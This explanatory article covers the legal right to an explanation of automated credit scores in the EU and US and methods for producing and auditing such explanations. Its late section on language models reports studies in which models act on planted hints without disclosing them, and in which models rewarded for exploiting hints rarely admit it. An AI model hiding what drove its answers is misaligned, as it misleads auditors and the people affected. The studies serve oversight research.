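An Austrian mobile operator refused a customer a contract because of an automated credit check by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria. Yet her credit score was good, according to the blog post *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025). The agency told her only that it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight. In October 2019, an Austrian court found that this did not let her understand how the agency had arrived at her score, according to the text reproduced on datenrecht.ch, a Swiss website on data law.

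Her rights came from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. Article 22 generally prohibits fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects on someone. Where an exception applies, such as consent, the person can still give their view, contest the decision and ask for a human to intervene. Article 15 entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved". In December 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) ruled in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's dominant credit agency, that calculating a score can itself be an automated decision if another company relies heavily on it. An agency can therefore owe an explanation even when another company refused the contract.

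Dun & Bradstreet had lost, but the Vienna court that had to enforce the ruling was unsure what to order. According to cdbf.ch's *The credit scoring company must not disclose its algorithm*, the court thought the customer should receive the data behind each factor, the formula, the value the agency had assigned her for each factor, and the intervals within which different data get the same value. It also thought she should get a list of other people's scores under the same rule, from the six months before and after hers.

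The CJEU answered on 27 February 2025, in case C-203/22. According to its press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the agency must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the customer can understand which of her data it used and how. The court suggested telling her how far different data would have changed the result, which is a counterfactual explanation. Neither a formula alone nor a description of every step would be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible.

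This follows from the purpose of the right, which is to let people contest decisions. Few customers could tell from a page of coefficients that the agency had mixed them up with somebody else. An expert, however, could recalculate the score from the formula and the inputs, but not from a plain-language summary. The judgment therefore entitles the customer to an explanation she can understand, but not necessarily to one she can verify.

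A credit agency cannot flatly refuse to disclose information because it contains trade secrets or other people's data. The agency must give the disputed information to the data-protection authority or a court, which weighs the two sides' interests and decides how much the customer may see. For example, a judge could check other customers' scores to see whether the agency treated similar people alike, without showing those scores to the customer. The CJEU also ruled out an Austrian provision that generally denied access when it would endanger a trade secret.

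### How courts and regulators have applied the judgment

Austria's data-protection authority responded within two weeks with a circular to the trade association for financial services (Datenschutzbehörde, 2025). It warned that a general description of scoring would probably not be enough and that the explanation must concern the individual case. It added that it could fine companies that failed to comply.

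In May 2025, an Austrian federal court rejected another agency's claim to trade secrets because the agency had never specified what was secret. The court gave it four weeks to explain its scoring, according to PPC Land's *Austrian court mandates greater transparency in automated credit decisions*. The agency had denied making automated decisions, but the proceedings revealed that it had sent companies two scores for the complainant, both meaning "very good creditworthiness".

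The most detailed ruling so far is from Wiesbaden, in Germany. In July 2018, a bank refused someone a €5,000 loan after SCHUFA supplied a score of 85.96%, which the bank classed as a "significantly increased to high risk". SCHUFA had no record of missed payments. PPC Land's *German court says SCHUFA must explain why credit scores hurt consumers* reports that in November 2025 the court required SCHUFA to rank the factors by their influence on this score and explain how changes in the data would alter it, but let SCHUFA keep its formulas and comparison groups secret. The court gave permission to appeal.

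The score was low partly because the bank used a special SCHUFA scorecard for this loan, since people who take it out default more often than other borrowers. SCHUFA offered this as an explanation, but it had little to do with the applicant and didn't show why this particular person had scored badly. A ranking of personal factors alone would also be incomplete, because it would leave out the fact that the bank was comparing the applicant with an unusually risky group.

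Regulators have also enforced the duty to explain. Hamburg's data protection authority fined a financial company €492,000, according to HmbBfDI's *Zwischenbilanz 2025* (2025). The company had automatically rejected credit-card applications from several customers with good credit and failed to explain the decisions adequately. Austria's data protection authority ordered the agency KSV1870 to explain a score that had led to a man being denied an energy contract, and banned it from scoring him automatically again without his consent. The privacy group noyb (2025), which represented him, expected an appeal.

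In June 2026, Austria's highest administrative court ruled that general economic statistics used in a credit score are not the customer's personal data, so customers' right to a copy of their data does not cover them. PPC Land's *Statistical credit score inputs fall outside GDPR, Austrian court rules* notes that the court did not decide whether an agency must disclose such statistics when it explains its scoring logic.

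Germany has since put much of this into law. The Bundestag's *Gesetz zur Umsetzung der Richtlinie (EU) 2023/2225 über Verbraucherkreditverträge* (2026), in force since 20 November, requires anyone who calculates such scores to disclose on request the personal data and criteria used, the weights of the most influential ones, how meaningful the score is, and who received it. It also bans some inputs, including age, sex, addresses and payments into and out of bank accounts.

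### A score that people can add up themselves

A lender can avoid much of the difficulty of explaining a score by using a simpler model. SCHUFA has replaced its old percentages with a score from 100 to 999 that adds up points for twelve criteria. Its earlier scoring had more than 250 possible factors. About a quarter of the companies that used the old industry scores have switched, according to SCHUFA's *Are all corporate customers already receiving the new score*. Banks generally have to notify their supervisor and get its approval before switching.

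People still complained that they couldn't follow their scores. vzbv's *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026), a report by the federation of German consumer organisations, describes a man with over €300,000 in liquid assets and no debts who scored 695. Other people's ratings fell when the system changed, although their finances had stayed the same. SCHUFA would correct its record of how long one customer had lived at an address only if he paid for an official certificate. vzbv selected striking cases, so they don't show how common such problems are.

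Many of these complaints are about why a criterion counts, which a table of points does not explain. SCHUFA could answer them by publishing default rates for, say, people with a new credit card and people who have had one for 15 years. A 22-year-old complained that he scored lower for having a short credit history, as anyone his age would. The new law bans age as an input, but the age of someone's oldest credit card is a fairly good proxy for it.

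### The AI Act and US law

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation from the deployer, the organisation that uses a high-risk system to make a decision. A refused borrower could ask the bank for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The article applies only where EU law does not already grant such a right, so it will probably matter mainly where a person makes the final decision and Article 22 of the GDPR does not apply. cdbf.ch expects that C-203/22 could help courts interpret Article 86. The high-risk rules for credit scoring do not apply until December 2027, so it is doubtful whether a borrower can achieve much with the article before then.

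US law is older and more concrete. Under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that refuses a consumer credit must state the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant of the right to ask for them. Telling applicants that they failed to reach the required score is not enough. The official commentary advises that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help. It also allows the lender to name a factor, such as "length of residence", without saying how or why it counted against the applicant.

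A US applicant therefore gets some information without having to start a dispute, but it can be much less detailed than what the Wiesbaden court ordered. For example, an applicant who is given "length of residence" as a reason does not learn whether another year at the same address would have been enough.

### Sharing out the points

Suppose a bank's model uses only income and debt. Income is high if it is at least €3,000 a month, and debt is low if it is under €5,000. The bank lends to anyone who scores 50 or more.

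| | High debt | Low debt |
|---|---|---|
| Low income | 40 | 60 |
| High income | 50 | 90 |

An applicant with a low income and high debt scores 40, so the bank refuses the loan. The strongest applicants score 90. How much of the 50-point difference is due to income, and how much to debt?

Starting from 40, a high income alone adds 10 points and low debt alone adds 20. Together they add 50, so 20 points come only from the combination. If income changes first, it adds 10 points and debt then adds 40. If debt changes first, it adds 20 points and income then adds 30. Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a joint gain, take the average over both orders:

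- Income: (10 + 30) / 2 = 20
- Debt: (20 + 40) / 2 = 30

The shares add up to the full 50 points, with the 20 points from the combination split equally between income and debt. For the refused applicant, low income lowered the score by 20 points and high debt lowered it by 30.

Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, give the general formula for the share of an input j:

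φⱼ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S) ]

Here n is the number of inputs, S is any group of inputs that does not include j, and v(S) is the score the model gives using only the inputs in S. The last bracket is how much adding j to S changes the score, and the fraction is the share of all orderings of the inputs in which exactly those in S come before j. With two inputs, each fraction is one half.

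The number of groups doubles with each added input. Twelve inputs give 4,096 groups, which a computer can work through easily, but 250 inputs give a 76-digit number of groups. SHAP, the best-known software for this method, therefore relies on estimates and shortcuts. A score that adds points needs none of this, because each criterion contributes the same amount in any order.

### The choice of baseline

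Shapley values explain the difference between an applicant and a baseline, which in the example was the strongest possible applicant. The bank could just as well have chosen someone else. The refused applicant's score of 40 stays the same throughout:

| Baseline applicant | Baseline's score | Income's share | Debt's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| High income, low debt | 90 | −20 | −30 |
| High income, high debt | 50 | −10 | 0 |
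| Low income, low debt | 60 | 0 | −20 |

The applicant's only problem is income when compared with someone who has a high income and high debt, and only debt when compared with someone who has a low income and low debt. All three rows are correct, but they would lead to different letters to the applicant.

In the US, the commentary on Regulation B lets a lender select its reasons by comparing the applicant either with people who only just passed or with all applicants. In the example, the people who only just passed have a high income and high debt, so the reason would be income. If most applicants have a low income and low debt, comparing the applicant with all of them would make debt the main reason. A lender could lawfully give either reason, so it should choose one method in advance and keep to it.

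SHAP usually averages over many people instead of choosing one baseline applicant. This is less arbitrary, but the average still depends on who is in the group. An applicant for the loan in the Wiesbaden case would look better compared with the bank's risky borrowers for that product than with its mortgage customers.

### A simple model around one case

LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) takes a different approach. It doesn't need to know how the bank's model works, only what score it gives to any application. For the refused applicant, it would do the following:

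1. Create variations of the application and ask the model to score each one.
2. Give each variation a weight, so that those most like the real application count most.
3. Fit a simple formula to the weighted scores, with a fixed number of points for each input.

The example has only four possible applications. Suppose the real application has a weight of 1, those with one change have a weight of 1/4, and the one with both changes has a weight of 1/16. The best-fitting formula is 39.2 points, plus 14 for a high income and 24 for low debt. It gives the applicant 39.2 instead of 40. It gives the strongest applicant 77.2 instead of 90, because a formula that only adds points can't include the bonus for having both.

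The result also depends on how quickly the weights fall. If only the closest variations counted, LIME would give values near 10 and 20. If all four applications counted equally, it would give 20 and 30, the same as the Shapley values against the strongest applicant. Real models have too many possible variations to try, so LIME samples them at random, and two runs on the same applicant can give different values.

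### What would have changed the decision

A counterfactual explanation for the applicant would be, "With an income of at least €3,000 a month, you would have got the loan." This is true because the score would have been 50. Debts under €5,000 would also have been enough, with a score of 60. Both explanations are equally correct because each describes a different way to pass.

With more inputs there can be dozens of valid counterfactuals, and the bank has to choose which to show. Software often looks for the smallest change, but which change is smallest depends on how the software weighs a euro of income against a euro of debt. The easiest change also differs between people. Someone with savings could pay off part of a loan this week, while someone expecting a promotion might prefer to wait for a higher income. Showing two or three options would help both applicants.

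Some counterfactuals are useless as advice because the customer can't act on them, such as one that requires their oldest credit card to be ten years older. Others are harmful, such as one that tells a customer to stop switching to cheaper electricity suppliers. One person in vzbv's report believed that switching had lowered his score.

Advice can also go out of date. If the bank retrains its model during the six months an applicant spends paying off debts, low debt may no longer be enough. The explanation was correct when the bank gave it, but the applicant would reasonably feel misled. A bank could promise to honour its advice for a certain period, or at least state that the requirements may change.

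### Applicants, risk managers and supervisors

The people who ask for explanations have different uses for them:

| Method | Applicant | Bank's risk department | Supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley values | Shows which inputs cost the most points | Shows which inputs affect scores most across thousands of cases | Allows comparison between groups of customers if the baseline is fixed |
| LIME | Little use without help | Gives a quick look at one strange decision | Weak evidence, because the settings change the answer |
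| Counterfactuals | Shows what would have been enough | Reveals decisions that turn on tiny differences | Shows whether some groups have to change much more than others |

Applicants also need to see the recorded inputs so that they can spot mistakes, such as a debt of €5,000 recorded as €50,000. None of the three methods provides these inputs on its own.

Supervisors may need to compare explanations as well as outcomes. Popoola and Sheppard give a hypothetical example of two borrowers who differ only in the group they belong to. The model approves both, so an audit of approval rates finds nothing wrong. But the model penalises one borrower more for debt and rewards the other more for income, which could affect decisions about similar applicants with slightly weaker finances. Comparing explanations assumes that they accurately reflect the model, and that assumption needs separate testing.

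Bank supervisors mostly treat explainability as part of model risk, the risk of losses from wrong or misused models. The Financial Stability Institute, part of the Bank for International Settlements, reviewed this approach in *Managing explanations* (2025). It found that existing guidance often covers explainability only indirectly, through requirements such as documentation and validation, and that methods like SHAP and LIME have serious weaknesses. It suggested that supervisors could accept a complex model that is hard to explain if it performs better and the bank has adequate safeguards. For models that determine how much capital a bank must hold, supervisors could limit their use to certain types of loan or set a minimum for the amount of capital they calculate.

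The Bank of England's model-risk principles, in force since May 2024, fit this approach. Under them, a bank can consider poor explainability when it rates a model's complexity, and it should scrutinize more complex models more closely.

This is a sensible way to protect a bank from its own models, but it doesn't help a refused applicant. A bank can't turn down a request under Article 15 by showing that its model performs better on average, and under C-203/22 a model's complexity does not excuse a company from explaining it. A bank might therefore satisfy its supervisor with a model that it can't lawfully use for automatic refusals.

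### What a lender has to store

Lenders often explain a decision years after making it. In the Wiesbaden case, more than seven years passed between the score and the ruling. A lender therefore needs the same basic log as the hiring company, with the model version, the inputs as the model received them and the pass mark. Recording the time of the decision lets the lender check which rules were in force and, for example, whether a debt repayment had already arrived.

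The lender should also keep the records an auditor needs to recalculate the explanation and compare it with the applicant's letter. These include the settings of the explanation software and the explanation the lender sent. Nobody can reproduce the Shapley values without the baseline, and if the baseline was an average, the lender needs a record of the group of customers used to calculate it. For LIME, the lender should keep the starting value of the random number generator, because otherwise a second run may not match the first.

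The new German law requires scoring companies to store for one year the information needed for an explanation. US lenders must generally keep consumer credit applications and related records for 25 months. Disputes can last longer than either period. The Wiesbaden applicant asked for an explanation within weeks, but the data-protection authority did not reject the complaint until June 2020, when a one-year period would already have ended. A lender should suspend deletion as soon as someone contests a decision. It can't keep every record forever, because the GDPR does not allow companies to hold personal data longer than necessary.

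The record is more convincing if the lender signs it on the day of the decision, because after a complaint the lender has a motive to replace an embarrassing input or choose a more flattering baseline. A signed record in an append-only log makes such changes detectable if someone outside the company has a copy of the log's digest.

### Signed evidence packets

In *Causal Evidentiary Governance for High-Risk Machine Learning Systems*, published in September 2026, Kareem and Çeliktaş of Işık University in Istanbul proposed a format for such records called a decision-evidence packet. Each packet covers the inputs, the prediction, each causal route's share of that prediction, the time, the model's identifier and the version of the bank's policy. The bank signs the packet and adds its digest to a hash tree.

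The bank must publish a causal diagram before it uses the model. The diagram shows which factors influence which others and marks each path as permitted or forbidden. For example, a bank might permit sex to affect a decision through income but forbid any direct effect. Every packet contains the diagram's digest, so the bank can't change the diagram after a complaint without detection.

Kareem and Çeliktaş use the diagram to calculate a causal harm rate. This is the share of applicants whose decision would change if their sex were different and affected the result only through forbidden routes. They tested it on 10,000 invented applicants, whose overall characteristics matched statistics from the Palestine Monetary Authority:

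| Simulated lending rule | Men approved | Women approved | Causal harm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No added bias | 32.1% | 25.5% | 1.2% |
| Sex matters only through permitted routes | 32.1% | 25.5% | 0% |
| Direct penalty for women | 45.0% | 16.3% | 43.0% |
| Penalty for applicants over 55 | 30.6% | 20.9% | 38.6% |

The rate clearly detects the direct penalty, but so does comparing 45% with 16%. The rate is more useful in the second row, where it separates whether there is a gap in approvals from whether that gap has a forbidden cause. In the last row, the paper treats the age penalty as hidden discrimination, but age does not depend on sex in the simulation, so it is hard to see why changing someone's sex would reverse so many decisions.

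The audit's result depends on the diagram. When the researchers omitted the direct route from sex to the decision, the measured rate for the direct penalty fell from 43.0% to 1.2%, and the audit no longer showed the discrimination. A bank could get a similar result by marking a suspicious route as permitted. Publishing the diagram would at least let outsiders dispute it.

No real lender has tried the system, but the researchers also tested it on German Credit, a standard set of 1,000 real loan records. They measured a causal harm rate of 20.4%, while men's and women's approval rates differed by 8.7 percentage points. They conclude that ordinary measures understate the harm. But they assumed that a forbidden direct effect existed, and nobody knows the true rate for these records, so the test can't show which figure is closer to it.

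The prototype should be fast enough for SCHUFA, which receives roughly 320,000 enquiries a day. With 32 parallel workers, it produced about 4,120 packets a second, so it could handle a day's enquiries in under a minute and a half. The proofs are also small. A proof for 10,000 records can need up to 93 digests, or about three kilobytes. The tree has three levels, and each joins 32 branches, so a proof needs up to 31 digests per level. The paper gives the proof size as three digests, but that is the number of levels.

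The packets would have two gaps for a refused applicant. Their listed contents do not include a baseline for comparing income or debt. The counterfactual in each packet describes what would have happened if a protected characteristic such as sex had been different. This helps detect discrimination but does not tell the applicant how to qualify for a loan.

The design also assumes that the bank issuing the packet is honest. A dishonest bank could sign a packet with false inputs, or prepare two packets for the same decision and show the auditor the better one. Sending the applicant the inputs and the packet's digest with the refusal would help against both. The applicant could spot a wrong debt figure, and the bank could not later present a different packet as the original.

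## Testing whether explanations are true

A signed record can prove which explanation a lender sent, but not that the explanation was correct. Auditors can't check the explanation against the model's true reasons, because the explanation was supposed to find them. They therefore test faithfulness indirectly, by working out how the model should behave if the explanation is right and checking whether it does.

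### Removing inputs and keeping them

There are four common tests:

- **Removal:** take away the inputs that the explanation names as most important. The output should change a lot.
- **Keep-only:** take away everything else. The output should stay about the same.
- **Randomisation:** replace what the model has learned with random numbers. The explanation should change.
- **Repetition:** explain a nearly identical case. The explanation should hardly change.

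*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) gives the usual names for the first two measures. Comprehensiveness is the drop in the model's output when the named inputs are removed, and sufficiency is the drop when only those inputs remain. A good explanation has high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency.

Most models can't run with an input missing, so the auditor has to replace it, often with the average. Suppose an applicant owes €20,000, repays €400 a month and gets a credit score of 40, while the average applicant owes €5,000 and repays €100 a month. One explanation attributes the score to the debt and another to the repayments.

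| Record | Debt | Monthly repayment | Score | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As submitted | €20,000 | €400 | 40 | – |
| Debt replaced | €5,000 | €400 | 60 | 20 |
| Repayment replaced | €20,000 | €100 | 95 | 55 |
| Both replaced | €5,000 | €100 | 85 | 45 |

The explanation that attributes the score to the repayments does much better on the removal test. But suppose everyone in the training data repaid about 2% of their debt each month. The data then includes no one who owes €20,000 and repays €100, so the model's score of 95 is little more than a guess. Only the last row describes a realistic applicant. It shows that debt and repayments together lowered the applicant's score by 45 points, but not how much each contributed.

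*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) therefore accepts a removal test only if the model's training covered that kind of altered input. Retraining the model without the input avoids the unrealistic records, but it produces a different model from the one that made the decision. Another solution is to attribute the decision to groups of related inputs. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that attributions to single inputs can fail even for very simple models when the inputs are correlated, and that attributions to groups can succeed.

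### The 2018 sanity checks

Explanations of image models are often saliency maps, pictures that highlight the pixels that supposedly mattered most. They can look very convincing, since the map for a photograph of a bird shows the bird's outline.

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether saliency maps depend on the model at all. They replaced the learned weights of trained networks with random numbers, layer by layer, starting at the output, and compared the new maps with the originals after each step. In another experiment, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained networks to memorise them.

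Two methods, Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM, failed. Their maps barely changed even when every weight was random. Plain gradients, which measure how strongly the output reacts to a tiny change in each pixel, passed, and so did GradCAM. Integrated Gradients gave a mixed result. The bird was still visible after several blocks of layers had become random, but the correlation between the old and new pixel values had fallen to zero as soon as the top layers changed. (This measure took account of whether each pixel counted for or against the answer.)

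The researchers also ran an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines without a trained model. Its pictures looked strikingly similar to some of the maps. A person who judges a map by whether it highlights the bird may therefore be approving what is only an outline of the photograph.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the results of these checks depend on the data. Guided Backpropagation also passed on images built to contain several objects, only one of which determined the label. Failing a check is therefore a reason to distrust a method on that task, but not necessarily on others. Passing does not show that a method's explanations are correct, because an explanation can depend on the model and still highlight the wrong inputs.

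### When methods and tests disagree

Explanation methods often disagree about the same decision. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) interviewed data scientists about this and used their answers to define ways of measuring disagreement. 84% of them said they ran into the problem in their daily work.

Faithfulness tests also disagree, so the choice of test can determine which explanation does best. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, compared eight tests. Some check whether the attributions predict how much the score changes, while others are versions of the removal and keep-only tests. They proved that any two of three common tests can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders.

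Suppose a hiring model rejects anyone who lacks either a degree or a driving licence, and an applicant lacks both. An explanation that names only the missing degree fails the removal test, because the model would reject the applicant even if they had a degree. Lacking a degree is still enough for rejection, so the explanation passes the keep-only test.

Shanklin and colleagues argue that the two tests check different claims, so neither is wrong, and that the purpose of the explanation should decide which claim matters. They apply this to the notices that US lenders must send to refused applicants. Researchers at Wells Fargo proposed a procedure that groups related inputs into factors, uses Shapley values to divide the gap between the applicant and an approved reference customer among those factors, and reports the ones with the largest shares. Choosing reasons this way is equivalent to using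 one specific faithfulness test.

US rules support part of this choice, since the official commentary requires the stated reasons to describe factors the lender "actually considered or scored". But the notices are also meant to help applicants do better next time, and improving the factor with the largest share might not have been enough for approval. The rules do not specify whether the test should measure how well the reasons describe the lender's decision or how well they help applicants improve.

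The auditor should choose the test, the replacement values and the number of inputs to remove before seeing any results. Otherwise the company can search for a test that its explanations pass.

### Accurate models with unstable explanations

In *A Formal Methodological Framework for Auditing Robustness and Fidelity in Explainable AI* (August 2026), Ralinirina, Ralaivao and colleagues combine the repetition and removal tests in a single "Trust Score". They tried it on models that predict malnutrition levels in regions of Madagascar from 83 inputs, such as rainfall and rice production. They added a little random noise to each record ten times and measured how much the explanation changed. A stability of 1 means the explanation did not change.

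| Model | AUC | Stability with SHAP | Stability with LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.999 | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| XGBoost | 0.992 | 0.98 | 0.66 |
| Neural network | 0.999 | 0.69 | 0.74 |

All three models were almost perfectly accurate on the test records, but most of the explanations were noticeably unstable. The dataset is small, with 253 records in total and 30 in the audit, but the result is enough to show that an accurate model can have unreliable explanations.

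Even the 0.98 stability score is less impressive than it looks, because SHAP gave every input of the XGBoost model an importance of zero for some records. The researchers added a tiny constant so that they could compute the score, which makes two all-zero explanations count as identical. Any stability test will give a high score to a method whose explanations are always blank, even though they contain no information about the model's decisions.

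Fidelity, the other half of the Trust Score, has a more serious problem. Its formula gives 1 when removing the top inputs changes nothing, but the paper interprets a score near 1 as a sign that those inputs matter. For the neural network, the paper concludes that LIME's top three inputs are important because removing them gave a score of 0.984, but that score means the prediction moved by only about 1.6%.

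For XGBoost, removing the top three inputs moved the prediction by 38%, and removing 82 of the 83 moved it no further. The paper treats this as a failure of the test on an overconfident model, but it could equally mean that the explanations had found the inputs that matter. Removing three random inputs for comparison would help settle which interpretation is right. As it stands, only the stability results are usable, and an auditor who looked at the combined score alone would not notice this.

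### What attributions cannot reveal about a model

People often read a positive attribution for income as a sign that a higher income would raise the score. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that this inference is unsafe for a large class of methods. The reason is visible in a model with one input. Suppose the applicant earns €3,000 a month and the baseline is someone who earns €1,000:

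| Monthly income | Score from model A | Score from model B |
|---|---|---|
| €1,000 (baseline) | 40 | 40 |
| €2,500 | 55 | 70 |
| €3,000 (applicant) | 60 | 60 |
| €3,500 | 65 | 50 |

In both models, the applicant scores 20 points more than the baseline, so income gets an attribution of +20. But earning €500 more would raise the score in model A and lower it in model B. Someone who sees only the +20 can't tell which model the bank uses.

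The theorem generalises this example to models with many inputs. It has conditions on the method, the data and the model:

- The method is complete, meaning that the attributions add up to the difference between the applicant's score and the average baseline score. It is also linear, meaning that if a model simply adds up separate effects, each input gets the attribution it would get on its own. SHAP and Integrated Gradients meet both conditions.
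- The input can vary continuously around the applicant's value, and the baseline includes cases outside the range that the question is about.
- The model comes from a family flexible enough to combine any behaviour near the applicant with different straight-line behaviour further away. Moderately large neural networks qualify, but linear models do not.

Under these conditions, if a rule uses only the attribution to decide between two kinds of behaviour near the applicant, such as "rising" and "falling", its sensitivity and specificity, each measured on the worst-case model, add up to at most 1. Random guessing also achieves 1, so no such rule is guaranteed to do better than guessing on every model. SHAP may still be right about some models, and someone who knows more about the model may be able to draw valid conclusions.

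Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets, one of them about credit approval. They used attributions to predict whether raising or lowering an input would increase the output, and whether the output depended on the input at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Simpler methods that use only the model's behaviour near the case being explained, including plain gradients and LIME, sometimes did much better on tabular data. All the methods were close to random guessing on images.

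*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (October 2026), a benchmark, found a similar weakness inside language models. It compared SHAP values for 116 internal features with the effect of actually changing those features. The correlation was 0.26 to 0.28 for the size of the effect and indistinguishable from zero for its direction.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend asking the model directly. To find out whether an input matters, an auditor can try n random values within a range δ of the original and see whether the output moves by more than ε. If the output can't change faster than L times the change in the input, the chance of detecting a real effect is at least

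1 − (1 − 2ε / (L × δ))ⁿ

With ε = 1%, δ = 5% and L = 1, five tries give a 92% chance. Varying ten inputs together requires roughly 20,000 tries to raise the chance above 90%, which is still feasible for a credit model that responds in milliseconds.

### Fast decision models and planted rules

Some newer language models write no text and return only a probability for each allowed answer. Companies use them to route requests or flag urgent cases. Such a model gives no reasons, so an auditor has to infer them by altering the input. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (Delaunay, November 2026) audits seven of these models.

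One test case was an emergency note about a patient with sudden facial droop and slurred speech, typical signs of a stroke. The model gave a 98.7% probability that the patient needed immediate care. Deleting any single word changed this probability by less than one percentage point, because the other signs remained. A method that deletes one word at a time therefore ranked "glasses" and "insistence" among the five most important words. LIME and SHAP, which delete many combinations of words, ranked the stroke signs much higher.

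Delaunay also created cases with a known answer. The model received a rule, such as to classify a note as urgent whenever it contained the code word "saffron", and Delaunay checked that the model followed it before testing the explanations. The table shows how many of the words ranked highest were really code words:

| Rule | One word at a time | LIME | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| One code word | 95–100% | 95–100% | 95–100% |
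| Either of two words | 64% | 74% | 97–99% |
| Any of three words | 66% | 49% | 97–99% |
| Both of two words | 96–97% | 96–97% | 96–97% |

This is better evidence than an ordinary removal test because the true reason is known. An auditor could do something similar by training a copy of a company's model to follow a planted rule and testing whether the company's explanation software finds that rule. SHAP's good result does not contradict the theorem, because the theorem concerns how a model reacts to small changes in a continuous input, while this test was only about which words mattered.

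The form of the request also affected the answers. When Delaunay sent two questions about the same text together instead of separately, one model changed 15.2% of its answers to multiple-choice questions. An auditor therefore has to send requests exactly as the deployed system does.

### Reasons that language models state in words

Language models that generate text can be asked to explain their answers, and many produce a long chain of reasoning first. *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026) distinguishes unsound explanations, which name a factor that did not influence the answer, from incomplete ones, which omit a factor that did.

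Researchers usually measure incompleteness by planting a hint. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, gave 12 openly available models 498 multiple-choice questions, first without a hint and then with one that pointed to a wrong answer. If a model switched to the hinted answer, Young checked whether its reasoning acknowledged the hint. According to the main judge, another language model, it did so in 69.7% of 10,276 cases. A different automated procedure put the figure at 82.6%. The rate for individual models ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%, and it depended heavily on the hint:

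| Where the hinted answer supposedly came from | Cases in which the reasoning acknowledged it |
|---|---|
| The model's own earlier answer | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor | 53.9% |
| Hidden data attached to the question | 69.9% |
| The automated grading system | 77.7% |
| Unauthorised access to the answer key | 79.4% |

An earlier study from 2025, which Young's experiment follows, found much lower rates of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. Young measured 74.8% for DeepSeek-R1 and thinks the difference is partly due to more explicit hints. These percentages therefore can't be used to predict how often a model would mention, say, the influence of an applicant's age on a hiring decision. Training models to reason does seem to help. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) found that reasoning models mention such hints in their chains of thought significantly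 more often than models that also wrote out their reasoning but lacked this training.

The people affected by a decision usually see only the final answer, which is much less complete than the model's reasoning. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) searched 10,506 responses that had been influenced by a hint for words that referred to it. The words appeared only in the reasoning in 55.4% of responses, in both the reasoning and the answer in 32.4%, and in neither in 11.8%.

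Models also write explanations for another model's scores. *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026) found that these texts covered nearly all of the three inputs with the highest SHAP values, so they can be no more faithful than SHAP. They rarely mentioned protected characteristics such as sex. Outside one dataset, 45 of the 46 mentions were assurances that the scoring model had not used these characteristics. An auditor has to check such an assurance against the scoring model, because fluent wording is not evidence that it is true.

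The reason a model states may be unrelated to the number it gives. *Invisibilization as a Source of Probability Bias in Language Models* (2026) asked models for probabilities in cases that described people by race, gender and profession. The same written justification accompanied probabilities from 0.5 to 1.0.

A newer model's answers do not necessarily disclose more than an older one's. DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, released in December 2025, acknowledged the hint in its reasoning 89.9% of the time, more often than any other model Young tested. But a keyword search found the hint in only 5.3% of its answers, compared with 72.5% for the older DeepSeek-R1.

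A stated reason is more useful to an auditor when it is incriminating. If a hiring model writes that it marked an applicant down for being 54, the auditor has a strong lead, but the auditor learns little if the model doesn't mention age. In the second hint study, an average of about 33% of answers mentioned the hint. At that rate, ten independent answers would have only a 2% chance of all leaving it out. But the omissions are not independent. Young found that the answers of one model, GPT-OSS-120B, never mentioned the hint, although 93% of its reasoning did, so reading even a thousand of its answers would not have helped.

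A company should therefore log the reasoning as well as the answer and give auditors both, though the reasoning is not fully reliable either. Young cites an experiment in which models that had been rewarded in training for exploiting hints acknowledged doing so in fewer than 2% of cases.

### Better evidence than an explanation

A company under audit can make its explanations hide the real basis of a decision, as several studies in the survey by Popoola and Sheppard show. They conclude that explanations produced after the fact, without access to the inside of a model, can't certify that it treats people fairly. An auditor who suspects discrimination needs evidence that doesn't depend on the company's explanations.

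The most direct evidence of whether an explanation is true comes from the model's decisions. *A Removal Based Approach* gives the example of a model that compares two applicants for a nursing job, a 54-year-old man and a 26-year-old woman with different personal strengths. The model gives the man 26% and the woman 74%. An auditor could swap the applicants' ages and genders, keep their strengths the same, and run the comparison again. If the preference shifts with age and gender, they influenced the decision, regardless of the reasons given in the model's explanation.

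Repeating this for many pairs estimates how often such details change the outcome. If none of 1,000 exchanges changes a decision, the true rate is probably below 0.3%. Like the removal test, some exchanges create impossible people, such as a 26-year-old with 30 years of experience. The test also misses discrimination through other inputs, like a career break. Comparing the real rejection rates of similarly qualified men and women can reveal such discrimination, but it doesn't identify the cause.

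Access to the model lets auditors run such tests themselves and choose their own baselines for attributions. They should check that the digest of the file they are testing matches that of the deployed model. With the weights, they can also study how the model computes its answers, but those findings need checking too. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) describes two peer-reviewed studies that reached contradictory conclusions about the same mechanism in a neural network. A third study found that both were partly right but had used methods whose results could not be compared.

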